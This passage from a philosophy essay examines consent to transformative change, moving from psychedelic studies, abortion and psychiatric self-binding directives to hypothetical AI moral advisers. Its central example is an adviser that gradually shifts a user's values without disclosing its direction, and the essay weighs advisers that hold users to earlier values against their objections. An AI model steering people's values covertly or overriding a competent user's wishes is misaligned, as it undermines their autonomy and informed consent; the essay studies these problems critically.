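All of these arguments assume that one session can transform a person. Chiara Caporuscio thinks a session usually only begins the process. Her BMJ blog post from March 2026, *The trip is not the transformation*, compares the session to an epiphany, a sudden and vivid new way of seeing things. The new outlook lasts only if the person acts on it through many sober decisions about how to live and whom to spend time with. In the journal article behind the post, *Transient or transformative?* (2026), she argues that this partly eases the problem of consent, because the patient who signs the form also decides later, with a clear head, what to make of the experience.

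In support, the post mentions a study of people who attended retreats to take ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink from South America. They described inner transformations that their friends and family did not see. The post does not name the study, but its joke that a man whose ego has dissolved may still be rather a narcissist suggests that it is a 2023 paper on narcissism by Brandon Weiss and colleagues. In that study, 314 people rated themselves before a retreat, just afterwards and three months later, and 110 of them were also rated by someone who knew them. Participants reported feeling less entitled, but the people who knew them saw no significant change. The participants' own ratings changed only slightly and somewhat inconsistently, so they did not report a radical transformation either. As PsyPost's *Scientists examine whether ayahuasca ceremonies are linked to changes in narcissistic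 traits* points out, the study also had no control group, so it cannot show what caused any change.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Examining changes in personality following shamanic ceremonial use of ayahuasca*, Weiss, Miller and colleagues (2021) found more mixed results. They measured five broad personality traits in 256 people at three retreat centres. Three months later, participants rated themselves as less neurotic, meaning less prone to worry and low mood, by 0.53 standard deviations. They also rated themselves as more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience. People who knew them agreed that they had become less neurotic, by 0.39 standard deviations, and slightly more open, but reported no significant changes in the other three traits.

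So friends and family noticed that participants were calmer, but not that they were kinder or more dependable. The drop in neuroticism also appeared among participants who had not expected one. Again there was no control group, and a holiday abroad might also calm people. Some research on psilocybin found closer agreement. *Defining Transformative Experiences* reports that, in follow-ups at two and fourteen months, people in participants' communities gave accounts consistent with the participants' own reports of lasting changes in attitudes and behaviour.

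Interviews suggest that psychedelics can be transformative, but this evidence relies on self-report. For *A Transformative Trip?*, Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had used psychedelics at retreats. Twenty reported insights that seemed impossible to reach without the drug, and all participants but one reported some change in their identity, values, beliefs, desires or behaviour. Participants also felt that they had been capable of making the decision, partly because they had looked for information first, but they said this afterwards, when many had already changed.

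Caporuscio's account makes consent easier if the session leaves people's standards mostly intact. If it has already changed what a patient cares about, she will use her new standards to make decisions once she is sober. Villiger notes that people may also remain unusually suggestible for some time after the drug wears off. Still, over weeks of ordinary life, her family has time to object, and she may find that an insight no longer seems right once she is back at work.

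### Does the argument prove too much?

If nobody can give informed consent to a transformative experience, people may be unable to consent to many ordinary things. Joona Räsänen, for example, has argued that abortion can be transformative, and that consent to it may therefore be less secure than people assume. In *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, Sakr (2025) replies that the law has never required patients to foresee how a procedure will change them. Doctors must disclose the material clinical risks and the reasonable alternatives, and the patient must choose voluntarily. The law accepts consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery on these terms.

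Sakr adds that continuing a pregnancy is at least as unpredictable as ending one. Childbirth and parenthood can change a woman's health, finances and outlook, but nobody demands a special consent procedure before she gives birth. If unpredictability undermines the choice to have an abortion, it also undermines the choice to continue the pregnancy. Sakr concludes that autonomy does not depend on foresight, and warns that claims that abortion needs special caution have served to justify waiting periods and "protective" counselling.

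A pregnant woman cannot avoid a possibly transformative outcome by refusing to choose, so rejecting her consent would not protect her from one. This is a strong reply to anyone who uses transformative experience to cast doubt on abortion in particular. Jacobs makes a similar point about parents deciding on treatment for a gravely ill child. They may have to choose between the child's death and a life with permanent disability, and doing nothing could transform them as much as any treatment.

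This reply is weaker against Jacobs, who does not treat the lack of foresight as a reason to forbid anything and would apply his argument to any transformative treatment. The symmetry also does not hold for Karin. If she had never subscribed, she would probably have gone on paying the rent and thinking much as she did before. She could have kept roughly the same values, an option a pregnant woman may not have.

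Sakr's legal point is also limited, because a choice can be legally valid without being well informed in Jacobs's second sense. But the warning about double standards applies to AI. Churches, universities and novels all change people's values, and readers aren't asked for formal consent before they start a novel. A rule that required a long disclosure from AI advisers alone would need a justification. One possibility is that a company, unlike a novelist, can measure how its adviser changes the values of thousands of users and choose the direction of that change, while each user sees only their own conversations.

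Sakr recommends supporting people as they decide instead of expecting them to foresee the outcome, building on what Neil Levy and Dominic Wilkinson call scaffolded consent. For abortion, this means accurate information, counselling that does not steer the patient, protection from coercion, and no needless delays. Karin could have had similar support, such as regular conversations with someone who had no stake in whether she kept the subscription.

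### From the clinic to the chatbot

*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* discusses psychedelics and "Socratic AI" as ways for people to improve themselves morally by choice. According to the paper, both assist a person's moral development without determining its result, which leaves room to think critically about reasons. This comparison concerns moral enhancement, and applying the clinical arguments about consent to a chatbot is a further step, because Jacobs, Villiger, and Smith and Sisti were writing only about patients.

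Their arguments depend on conditions that a supervised clinic can often meet and Karin's adviser mostly did not.

| Condition | Severely depressed patient in a psilocybin trial | Karin with her adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A starting state the person wants to leave | Yes | No, she was content with her outlook |
| Evidence of benefit | Preliminary, mostly about symptoms | None that her outlook would improve |
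| A defined session | Yes, with preparation beforehand | No, most evenings for a year |
| A professional duty of care | Yes | Not clearly |
| A direction the person can hear about beforehand | Partly, for example "more spiritual" | Possible, but the company did not disclose one |

Villiger's argument depends on the person wanting to leave their starting state. Karin wanted to be better, but she did not think her loyalty to her father was an affliction. Some users would come closer to meeting this condition. Suppose a man has hated his brother for ten years over an inheritance and wishes he could stop. He can say what he wants to be rid of, and many possible outcomes would be better by his own present standards. That gives him a good reason to ask an adviser for help with the hatred, but not to accept a new view of what anyone owes their family, just as a depressed patient can want to recover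 without wanting to find God.

Evidence of benefit is harder to obtain for moral change than for depression treatment. A patient and her doctor can agree before treatment that fewer symptoms would be an improvement, and she will probably still agree afterwards. Karin's views in December and January differ on whether stopping the rent was an improvement. The experiments by Teng and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues showed that chatbots can change people's moral judgements, but not whether the new judgements were better. The calculation that favoured psilocybin cannot be done in Karin's case, because the same result counts towards *p* by her December standards and towards *q* by her January ones.

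The lack of a defined session partly helps the user. According to the review *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, it is especially difficult to establish whether patients can make decisions during the drug experience. Karin had a clear head throughout and could have stopped on any evening. By Villiger's reasoning, she was better placed to reconsider than a patient halfway through a psychedelic session. But that chance is of little use to someone who, like Karin, does not notice the change in time. Villiger's stages are a safeguard in a new relationship because the person usually knows that something is happening.

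Karin also had no equivalent of the sober period Caporuscio describes, when a psychedelic patient goes home without the drug and decides what to do about the experience. Her adviser suggested the new way of looking at the rent, and she was still consulting the adviser when she planned how to tell her father. A month without the adviser before any large decision would give users something closer to a sober period, though it would not undo a change that had already happened.

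Jacobs observes that a customer who orders champagne at a club has agreed to pay for it even if nobody mentioned the price. Consent to medical treatment must meet a higher standard because patients are vulnerable and doctors know much more than they do. Those reasons also apply to a company that sells moral advice and knows how it tends to change people, though the company might argue that it needs only the consent that is enough for an ordinary purchase because it has no doctor's duty of care. The reasons support at least a duty to find out how the advice changes people and to tell users, even if the company owes them nothing else that a doctor would.

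The direction in which an AI adviser changes people's values could in principle be easier to predict than the direction of change from psilocybin, since the two chatbots that Lyu and colleagues tested each moved people towards the theory it argued for. A company could randomly assign volunteers to use its adviser or no adviser for several months, then compare the two groups' judgements. It would need to repeat the trial for each new version of the underlying model, which might shift judgements in a different direction. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would have a harder task, because users ask it all kinds of questions and it may lead them in different directions.

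### A disclosure for an AI adviser

If Karin's company had run such a trial and wanted her permission in January, it could have adapted Smith and Sisti's wording and shown her the following text. The figures are invented.

> This adviser will discuss moral questions with you. In our tests, it argued for treating strangers and relatives equally more often than for putting family first. Over several months, your view of what you owe other people may change, perhaps without your noticing, and no single conversation is likely to cause it. Among people who were supporting a relative when they joined, 14 in 100 had stopped doing so after a year, compared with 6 in 100 similar people who did not use the adviser. Most people whose views changed were glad, but this is not a recommendation, because they might have been just as glad of a different change. Your family may notice a change before you do,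 and it may hurt them. We earn more the longer you subscribe. You can stop using the adviser at any time, but stopping may not bring back your earlier views, and by then you may not want them back. Which of your present commitments would you be sorry to lose? Who would you want to tell you if you were losing one?

This would have corrected the most ordinary fault in Karin's consent. After reading the first two paragraphs, she could not have thought the company was only offering to help her meet her existing standards.

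It would still leave out what the change is like, and testimony from former users would have the same limit that Jacobs finds in testimony from former patients. Karin also would not learn whether she is one of the eight in a hundred people whose decision the adviser seems to have changed.

The text also leaves out whether the adviser is right. A leaflet about psilocybin can leave open whether God exists, because taking the drug doesn't involve hearing a case for either answer. Karin's adviser would spend a year arguing for one answer, and she might reasonably want to see its best arguments and the best replies before she started. But if she read them and found the adviser's arguments convincing, part of the change would have happened before she signed.

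Disclosure can influence people too. Villiger reports that some researchers think psychedelics amplify patients' expectations, so testimony that prepares patients for the experience may also shape it. A user who reads that her view of family will probably change might start looking for signs of the change. She might equally become more guarded, and the adviser would then change fewer people. By Smith and Sisti's reasoning about suggestibility, neither possibility would excuse the company from telling users.

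The disclosure would have helped Karin to refuse more than it helped her to accept. In January, she would have seen an extra eight people in a hundred giving up on a relative as a serious risk, and she could have declined for her own reasons. If she had accepted, she would have authorized the year, but the disclosure would have given her little reason to think it was right for her by the standards she held then. The man who wants to stop hating his brother could accept on better grounds, provided the company's tests showed that the adviser helps with hatred and usually leaves the rest of a person's outlook unchanged.

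## Can people bind their later selves by a Ulysses contract?

A disclosure like that one would have warned Karin in January, but it would not have stopped her from changing. If she had also wanted protection, she could have made a Ulysses contract, telling the company to send her father the rent from her account every month and to ignore her if she later asked it to stop. Psychiatric patients already make such arrangements, some of which are binding under Dutch law. The difficulty in Karin's case is that by December she would be a competent adult with settled views, asking for control of her own money.

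### What Ulysses could count on

Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him beg his crew to untie him. He also knew that the song would stop affecting him once the ship had passed the island, and that he would then be glad they had ignored him. So the crew did not have to choose between two versions of their captain, because he wanted the same thing before and after the song and was in no state to judge while he heard it.

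In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster treated self-binding, or precommitment, as a tool for people who know their will is weak. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) sets out Elster's five conditions for it. A person must decide something now in order to make a later decision more likely. She must do more than add to her later options. She must start some process in the outside world, because resolving to be strong tends to fail. Binding herself must be easier than making the later decision unaided, and she must do it by acting, not by failing to act. A smoker who refuses to buy another packet has bound himself, but one who leaves her cigarettes at home by mistake has not, although she may smoke just as little.

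Karin's order about the rent would meet all five conditions. But the conditions describe how a person can bind herself, without settling when other people may hold her to that commitment. They don't require that her later judgement be impaired, or that she come to agree with her earlier self again.

In 1979 Elster suggested that regular elections could be a way for voters to bind themselves against their own impulsiveness, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he called this suggestion a mistake. He argued that the people who write a constitution may mostly bind others, and that a society has little outside itself that could force it to keep its commitments. He thought that some part of a person can plan for the long term and restrain the impulsive parts, but that no group in a society has an inherent claim to restrain the others.

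Elster withdrew the claim about societies but kept the one about individuals. Yet his doubt about societies also seems to apply to an individual whose values change for good. Karin in December has thought about what she owes people and reached a different answer. That makes her more like a later generation than an impulse that a wiser part of her should restrain, and Elster had already written in 1979 that no generation has a legitimate right to bind its successors.

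The reasons that made it acceptable to keep Ulysses tied to the mast do not apply to her. She can follow an argument and explain why she changed her mind, her new outlook will not wear off, and nobody has reason to expect that she will one day thank the company for overruling her.

### The landowner and his wife

Derek Parfit described a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he loses his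 ideals and asks her to let him revoke the document.

The best argument for the wife refusing her husband's request is that she promised his younger self she would. The young man foresaw exactly this request, and the promise would have been worthless from the start if the older man could release her just by asking. She may also feel that she owes loyalty to the man she married and that he is no longer there to release her.

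The best argument for giving in is that people can normally release others from promises made to them. If the older man is the same person as the younger one, he can release his wife. If he is a different person, it is hard to see what right the younger man had to give away the older man's inheritance. Parfit's view that earlier and later selves can be more or less strongly connected makes this dilemma less stark but does not remove it. A weaker connection gives her more reason to think that the older man cannot release her, but it also means the younger man had less authority over him.

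The Russian could have avoided the problem by promising the land to the peasants. They would then have had a claim that a change in his ideals would not have cancelled, just as a man who stops caring about a friend still has to repay the friend's loan. Karin could likewise have promised her father five years of rent. She would still have owed it to him in December, whatever she then thought about strangers. The company could then have reminded her of that debt, which is much easier to defend than enforcing the opinions she held in January.

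The Russian's document is also limited, because it gives away his land but leaves him free to become conservative. If he had asked his wife to keep him a socialist, by hiding newspapers or driving off his new friends, she would have needed a much stronger justification than her promise.

### A contented woman with dementia

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had written about. Margo read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped from day to day. She repeatedly painted much the same picture, and the student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, when she was fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. In this hypothetical case, she now catches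 pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thought that doctors should respect the document. He distinguished a person's experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from her critical interests in living a life that is good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but years of dementia at the end may make her life worse by the standards she lived by. He also argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own characters. Margo can no longer do this, so no new autonomous decision has replaced her old one, which still stands under what Dworkin called precedent autonomy.

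Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who had criticised psychiatric Ulysses contracts a decade earlier, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that many people take life more or less as it comes rather than living by an overall plan. Those who sign such documents often know little about what dementia is like and may imagine more misery than they would feel. They get no chance to revise their instructions once they know better. Meanwhile, the woman the doctor is treating enjoys her days and has an interest in continuing to live.

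Dresser's point about knowledge is close to Paul's about transformative experience, since a healthy woman cannot know what it will be like to be Margo. Her point counts heavily against a document signed out of fear of suffering, but less against one signed by a woman who knew she might be contented and did not want her life to end that way. That woman did not need to imagine the experience, because her objection was never about how it would feel. In 1999, Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin on different grounds, arguing that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things, even if they need help to act on what they value, so they have not lost everything that makes their present wishes authoritative.

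In Karin's case, though, both sides would listen to the later self. Dworkin lets Margo's earlier decision stand because she can no longer make a competent one, which isn't true of Karin. Dresser would listen to Margo even though Margo isn't competent, so she would have even more reason to listen to Karin. The leading defence of binding a later self therefore doesn't support binding one who is competent.

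| Who objects | Competent when objecting? | Will the earlier outlook return? |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses at the mast | No | Yes, within hours |
| A patient in a severe manic episode | Often not | Usually, on recovery |
| Margo | Not for decisions about treatment | No |
| The Russian in middle age | Yes | Probably not |
| Karin in December | Yes | Probably not |

### How self-binding works in psychiatry

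Clinicians and lawmakers have created real Ulysses contracts, which they usually call self-binding directives, for the patient in the second row. A person with an illness that comes and goes uses the directive to ask for hospital admission or treatment during a future episode, even if she refuses it then.

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first case report of someone using a Ulysses contract. Jessica, as the paper calls her, is a widowed mother in her fifties who has lived with bipolar disorder for decades. When she is becoming manic, doctors often prescribe olanzapine, which makes her gain weight. She thinks she should stay on it when she is well, but when she is manic, she cares more about avoiding the weight gain than calming the mania, and she stops taking it. Her mania changes her priorities as well as her grasp of the facts,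 but she expects the change to pass, and she has been through it often enough to describe it.

The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and revised them in 2020. The law, as published on the government site Officiële Bekendmakingen, requires the patient to be at least sixteen and able to weigh her own interests, and an independent doctor or other approved expert must confirm that she can. She and the clinician responsible for her care then write down the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm. They also specify the care, its maximum length, the conditions for ending it, how long the directive is valid and which relatives to contact. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director sign the directive.

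According to Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, once the trigger occurs, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment before the directive takes effect. Withdrawing a directive takes as much formality as making one, including a new statement of capacity. This stops a patient from revoking it while manic, but it also means that a patient who has calmly changed her mind must prove her competence before she can withdraw it.

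Other countries bind people less tightly. In England and Wales, Jessica's directive has no legal force of its own. It asks professionals to assess her for compulsory admission when certain signs appear, and its template has a section where patients describe how they think, talk and behave when they have lost the capacity to decide. Two doctors and a specially approved professional, often a social worker, must still agree that detaining her is necessary and lawful. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that people in Germany cannot order their own future compulsory treatment. Germans can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal. Gloeckler and colleagues note that Germans can revoke such a document without any formalities. They think this makes sense because someone who revokes a refusal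 is only agreeing to care.

Most of this literature accepts that a Ulysses contract should not override a patient who has decision-making capacity. Scholten and colleagues hold that doctors may not override a patient who can still competently refuse, even if the early signs described in her directive have appeared. A 2024 review, *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment*, reports wide agreement that competent patients can revoke their earlier consent. Some writers have proposed enforcing directives regardless of capacity, or ranking a patient's long-term values above those she holds when ill. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020) opposes such contracts, noting that the patient is likely to be legally competent when doctors enforce them. A contract that held Karin to her January values would also go beyond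 the usual limit, and she would not even have an illness to explain her change of mind.

### What patients think of it

Patients have some authority on this question because many have lived through the episodes in which their own earlier instructions would overrule them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding was a good idea, 90 (10 percent) did not, and nearly all the rest were undecided.

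The researchers also analysed the written reasons of 565 respondents, 463 of whom were in favour. Of those, 411 (89 percent) said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. Similar shares of supporters and opponents had been in hospital (63 and 57 percent), but a somewhat larger share of supporters had been detained by doctors (36 percent, compared with 25 percent of opponents). Being detained had evidently not turned most of them against asking for compulsory care.

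The support is probably weaker in the wider population of patients. Only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list, including carers, completed a questionnaire. Respondents first read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, then answered whether others should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with during an episode. The question did not mention detention or forced medication, so someone could have said yes while thinking mainly of a preferred hospital.

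Of the 65 respondents who rejected self-binding in their written answers, 26 said their thinking when unwell was still valid. One described enjoying mania, being productive and making important progress in life during it, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway. Other patients' reports of distorted thinking do not settle whether this respondent or the psychiatrist is right about how good the manic state is. Karin would be in a similar position in December, except that nobody could point to a diagnosis.

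There is less evidence from people who have used directives. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven Dutch patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most said that directives increased patients' autonomy, and they did not raise ethicists' objections about changes of mind and expired consent. But the researchers found them through psychiatrists who had worked with directives, so people who had decided against one were missing. Few Dutch patients have a directive, and legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, although a crisis can develop in days.

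The interviews also show how hard it is to recognise a trigger. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but the patient could not say where that ended and mania began. Another patient's sister warned the clinicians that things were going wrong. They had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right.

Jessica relapsed with her directive in place, and Stephenson and colleagues conclude that her experience supports directives as a way to increase autonomy. They chose her case partly because it showed self-binding clearly, so it cannot be used to estimate how often directives work. Larger studies cover advance statements in general. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* that systematic reviews found such statements can cut detentions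 by up to 25 percent, and that the 2025 reform of the Mental Health Act provides for services to offer them. Most of these statements record preferences and need not include a request to overrule the patient, so the figure is weak evidence about self-binding itself.

### "Do not let me be talked out of this"

A person could use a Ulysses contract to protect her current values or to commit herself to changing them. Karin could ask the adviser not to let her be talked out of her loyalty to her father, or she could ask it to finish making her more impartial even if she objected halfway through.

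Binding against change is easier to justify, because she knows the value she wants to protect. In January she could not imagine what impartial concern would be like, but she knew from experience what her father meant to her and why she would be sorry to lose that feeling. Enforcing the contract also need not involve much coercion. The adviser could decline to discuss what she owes her family and help her with everything else. If she wanted to hear the arguments, she could still read a book or ask her brother.

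But she does not know which arguments she is shutting out, and some may be good. A man who grew up despising his neighbours' religion could use the same contract to protect his contempt. This risk is a reason to let people lift the restriction when they are calm, and not to extend it beyond one company's product.

Paying the rent against her instructions would be harder to defend. The law does hold competent adults to some of their earlier decisions. Gamblers in Britain can exclude themselves from licensed gambling sites for a fixed period that they cannot shorten, and people can put money into an irrevocable trust. But those people have given up access to a product or ownership of property, for a purpose that a stranger can check, whereas Karin would be asking a company to treat her later moral judgement as a malfunction.

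A delay would keep much of the benefit. She could agree in January that any request to stop the rent would take effect only after a month, and that the adviser would not discuss the subject in the meantime. That would give her time to reverse a decision she made late at night after three hours of argument. If she still wanted to stop after the month, the company would have no good reason to think her judgement had temporarily failed.

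To enforce anything stronger, an AI would have to decide whether she had really changed her mind. Rothwell discusses a related problem that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised for Elster. A drinker gives his car keys to a friend with instructions not to return them that night. Unlike a time lock, the friend has to use judgement, for instance if the drinker's child needs a doctor. Rothwell replies that losing control is the whole purpose of handing over the keys. That is a fair answer for one evening, when everyone agrees about what drunkenness is. An adviser that held Karin to her contract would have to judge something much less clear, perhaps for years.

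Even an accurate adviser could be wrong about many of the people it holds to their contracts. Suppose that 100 users ask it to release them, and that it can tell a passing lapse from a considered change of mind nine times in ten. If 90 of the requests are lapses, as they might be among people in manic episodes, it will refuse 82 requests and be wrong about only one. If only 10 are lapses, which seems likelier among healthy adults who have spent a year thinking about ethics, it will refuse 18 requests and be wrong about half of them.

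The adviser would also be a poor choice of judge. Under Dutch law, the psychiatrist who reports to the court on a patient's present condition must be independent of the care provider and must not have given the patient care in the past year. An adviser that had talked to Karin most evenings, and whose maker earned money from her subscription, would fail both requirements. Someone outside the company would have to decide, and she would need a simple way to reach that person.

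### "Finish even if I object halfway"

People sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves to a change, because many worthwhile things are unpleasant in the middle. Someone learning the violin may know that she will want to give up in the third month. A man who has hated his brother for ten years might ask an AI adviser to take him through the whole history of their inheritance, and warn it that he will try to quit when they reach the will. If he does try to quit there, he will be doing what he predicted, for a reason he had already considered and rejected.

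His case is easier than most because his wish to lose the hatred rests on standards he already holds. A psychiatric directive has the same advantage, because the treatment it commits the patient to is meant to restore the outlook she had when she signed it.

Suppose that Karin had asked the adviser in January to make her more impartial, whatever she said later. In June she tells it to stop, because she has begun to feel cold towards her father and hates it. Her objection comes from values she already held when she signed the contract. If the adviser carries on, it will use the contract to override values she still holds, for the sake of an outlook she does not yet have. Ulysses' crew, by contrast, overruled a passing desire in order to protect what he cared about before and after it.

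She also knows more in June than she did in January. She has felt what the change is like and seen how it affects her father, and she couldn't have learned either from a description. A manic patient usually understands her situation less well when she objects than when she signed, which is a large part of the case for overruling her. Someone going through a transformative change often understands it better by the time she objects. Her objection may be the first real evidence of whether the change suits her.

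The company might answer that Karin would be grateful in the end. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had similarly suggested that parents' power over a child is limited by whether the child will eventually see that they were right. In a passage on moral education that Rothwell quotes, Elster objected that almost any scheme of education could be extended until it did "produce its own justification ex post facto". An adviser with permission to ignore objections could likewise continue until Karin stopped objecting, so her eventual gratitude would not show that the change was justified.

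It is also unclear when the adviser would have to stop. A Dutch directive must specify a maximum length for compulsory care and the conditions that would end it, and a patient who recovers can judge whether the treatment was right. Karin might set a limit of twelve months, but no recovery would restore a neutral point of view from which to assess the result. On Callard's account, forcing her to continue would also spoil what she was trying to do, because an aspirant has to respond to the reasons herself.

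An AI that enforced such a contract would need to distinguish the discomfort Karin had predicted from a discovery that she was making a mistake. A violin teacher can often do this, because sore fingers are easy to recognise and have no bearing on whether music is worth learning. But discomfort at a moral change may itself be a judgement. Karin's guilt about her father could be a habit she wants to outgrow or an accurate perception that she is wronging him, and the AI could not tell which without first deciding the moral question they were arguing about. It would also have to keep working on someone who had told it to stop, whereas a contract against change would mostly require it to stay silent.

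A weaker arrangement would avoid these problems. Some of the people van Melle and colleagues interviewed said a directive can make compulsion unnecessary by reminding patients what they wanted when they were well and persuading them to accept care. When the man with the brother tries to quit, an adviser could likewise show him what he wrote at the start and ask whether this is the moment he had in mind. If he still wants to stop after reading it, the adviser should stop.

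## Should an AI adviser hold people to their earlier values?

Karin's conversations with the adviser in January could have left a record, even though she signed no contract. If it stored what she said about her father, by autumn it had evidence that she was moving away from something she had cared about. Its developers would have to decide whether it should remind her of her earlier view, argue for that view, or delete the old entry and advise her based on what she now believed.

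In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) discusses personalised advisers that would help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values a user began with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever values the user now holds. Lang calls this choice the Anchoring Problem. The first approach could hold back someone who has really changed, while the second could give her an excuse to abandon her values whenever they became inconvenient. The test of reflective endorsement in *Constructive Alignment* is closer to the second approach, because it measures a person's dissatisfaction by the preferences she has at the time of the assessment.

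A generic adviser, built to promote one creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, avoids the problem because its standards never change. Lang thinks the drawbacks outweigh this advantage, because people have little reason to choose such an adviser unless they already accept the creed, and it will give the same defence against their doubts however long they use it. Karin's adviser was closer to this kind, since it favoured impartial concern all year.

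### Who the user is and who she wants to be

Lang's adviser starts as an ordinary language model and learns about its user from interviews, questionnaires and data such as search history or purchases. It then builds a "digital duplicate" of her as she is now and a second model of her aspirational self, the person she wants to become. When she asks for advice, the adviser compares the two and gives the answer most likely to narrow the gap between them.

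The aspirational model is harder to build. A person may have only a vague idea of who she wants to be, or a romantic and contradictory one, and she may lose interest in a value once she knows it better. Lang therefore wants both models to stay open to revision. Karin's request to become "morally better" would have given an adviser little to build an aspirational model from.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Matthieu Queloz (2025) raises a deeper objection to personalising moral advice. He thinks truths about how to live do not form a tidy system, so an AI cannot work out what someone should do next from what she has said before. In a later exchange, which Lang quotes, he adds that a personalised system tries to predict what the person must decide for herself. Lang responds that the adviser should argue with her about the decision but leave it to her.

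### The lapsed vegetarian

Suppose a woman is staying with a generous host who has cooked a meat dish, and she asks her adviser whether to eat it. She has been eating meat lately, but her aspirational model describes a strict vegetarian, so the adviser suggests declining. She replies that she doesn't recognise that person.

Lang considers three explanations. The adviser may have built a bad model of her values. Perhaps she once said that she wanted to eat more thoughtfully, and the adviser took this to mean strict vegetarianism. Or the model was right in the spring and she has changed since, perhaps because she now thinks that accepting a host's food matters more. In either case the adviser should revise its model. The third explanation is that she still believes eating meat is wrong but wants the dish anyway, and disowns the belief because that is more comfortable than acting against it.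 Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. In that case, revising the model would help her deceive herself.

An honest user who knows herself well can tell an AI adviser whether its model of her was wrong ("I never wanted that") or her values have changed ("I no longer want that"). But a weak-willed user can say either of these when neither is true, and may believe it.

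Lang finds a harder case in work by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. Someone asks for utilitarian advice, finds it too demanding, and concludes that utilitarianism was wrong. He may have found a good objection to the theory, or he may be unwilling to give up his money. Lang points out that living up to one's values often feels intolerable when it requires a sacrifice, so the feeling does not show which explanation is right.

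Lang borrows a distinction from Callard to tell such cases apart. A traveller with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but nothing about loving music counts against loving mountains. The vegetarian's two points of view do conflict, because the taste of the meat still tempts her even though, from the view she endorses, it is no reason to eat it. Lang thinks the adviser should side with the endorsed view by default, but allows exceptions because the other view may be the beginning of a better one. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and an adviser that held Huck to his considered judgement would have told him to turn Jim in.

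### A burden of explanation, but no veto

Lang calls his solution co-reasoning. The adviser contributes patterns it has found over time, the user contributes knowledge of her own life, and each can ask the other for reasons. The adviser might ask the disillusioned utilitarian what he used to believe, what he felt when it suggested giving more away, and whether he had faced similar demands before.

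An AI adviser should ask the user for more explanation when an apparent change in her values is abrupt, large and poorly motivated than when it is small and has an obvious cause. She has to show that her values have changed, but not that the new ones are better. Guilt, or a sense of having betrayed herself, is some evidence of weakness of will, while estrangement from the old aspiration is some evidence of a real change. If the evidence is inconclusive, the adviser should leave its models unchanged and wait.

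The adviser cannot stop the guest from eating the meat. At most, it can refuse to revise its model of her, which is a far milder constraint than a Ulysses contract. But this refusal still favours her earlier values, because the adviser's later advice will keep steering her towards a vegetarianism she says she has given up.

*Self++* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that share decisions with their users, gives the user more control. Its adviser can remind someone that she used to put family time first, but she can edit her goals, decline a line of reasoning and override the defaults. This seems better for a competent adult, because she gets the reminder and can still end the argument. The drawback is that a weak-willed dinner guest could remove vegetarianism from her goals when she is tempted by the meat her host is serving.

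Lang's burden of explanation is also lightest for the changes that an adviser is most likely to have caused. Karin's change would have passed easily, because it was slow and had an argument behind every step. If she had come home after a week at her father's sickbed and announced that family came first after all, she would have had much more explaining to do. Conversation with an adviser will often produce slow, well-argued changes, while illness, love and bereavement can produce sudden ones.

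Developers could partly fix this by having the adviser compare a user's current values with those she held a year ago as well as last week, so that fifty small changes would count as one large one. *Moral Change or Noise?* notes that most current systems do not track such changes, so developers would have to add this feature.

### When the adviser caused the change

Lang recognises that an adviser might alter the values it describes, and calls this the Interference Problem. People tend to defer to machines more than they should, which is known as automation bias. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about her values and then start to live as if it were true. Lang expects the danger to be greatest for people who are isolated or impressionable, or who consult the adviser constantly.

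He replies that an adviser with no influence would be useless, so developers should ask which kinds of influence leave people in charge of their decisions. Advertisers, political campaigns, friends and relatives already shape what people value. A personalised adviser at least works from the user's own commitments, with her consent and under her oversight. She could choose how forceful it is, and it would default to a cautious style if she had no strong opinion.

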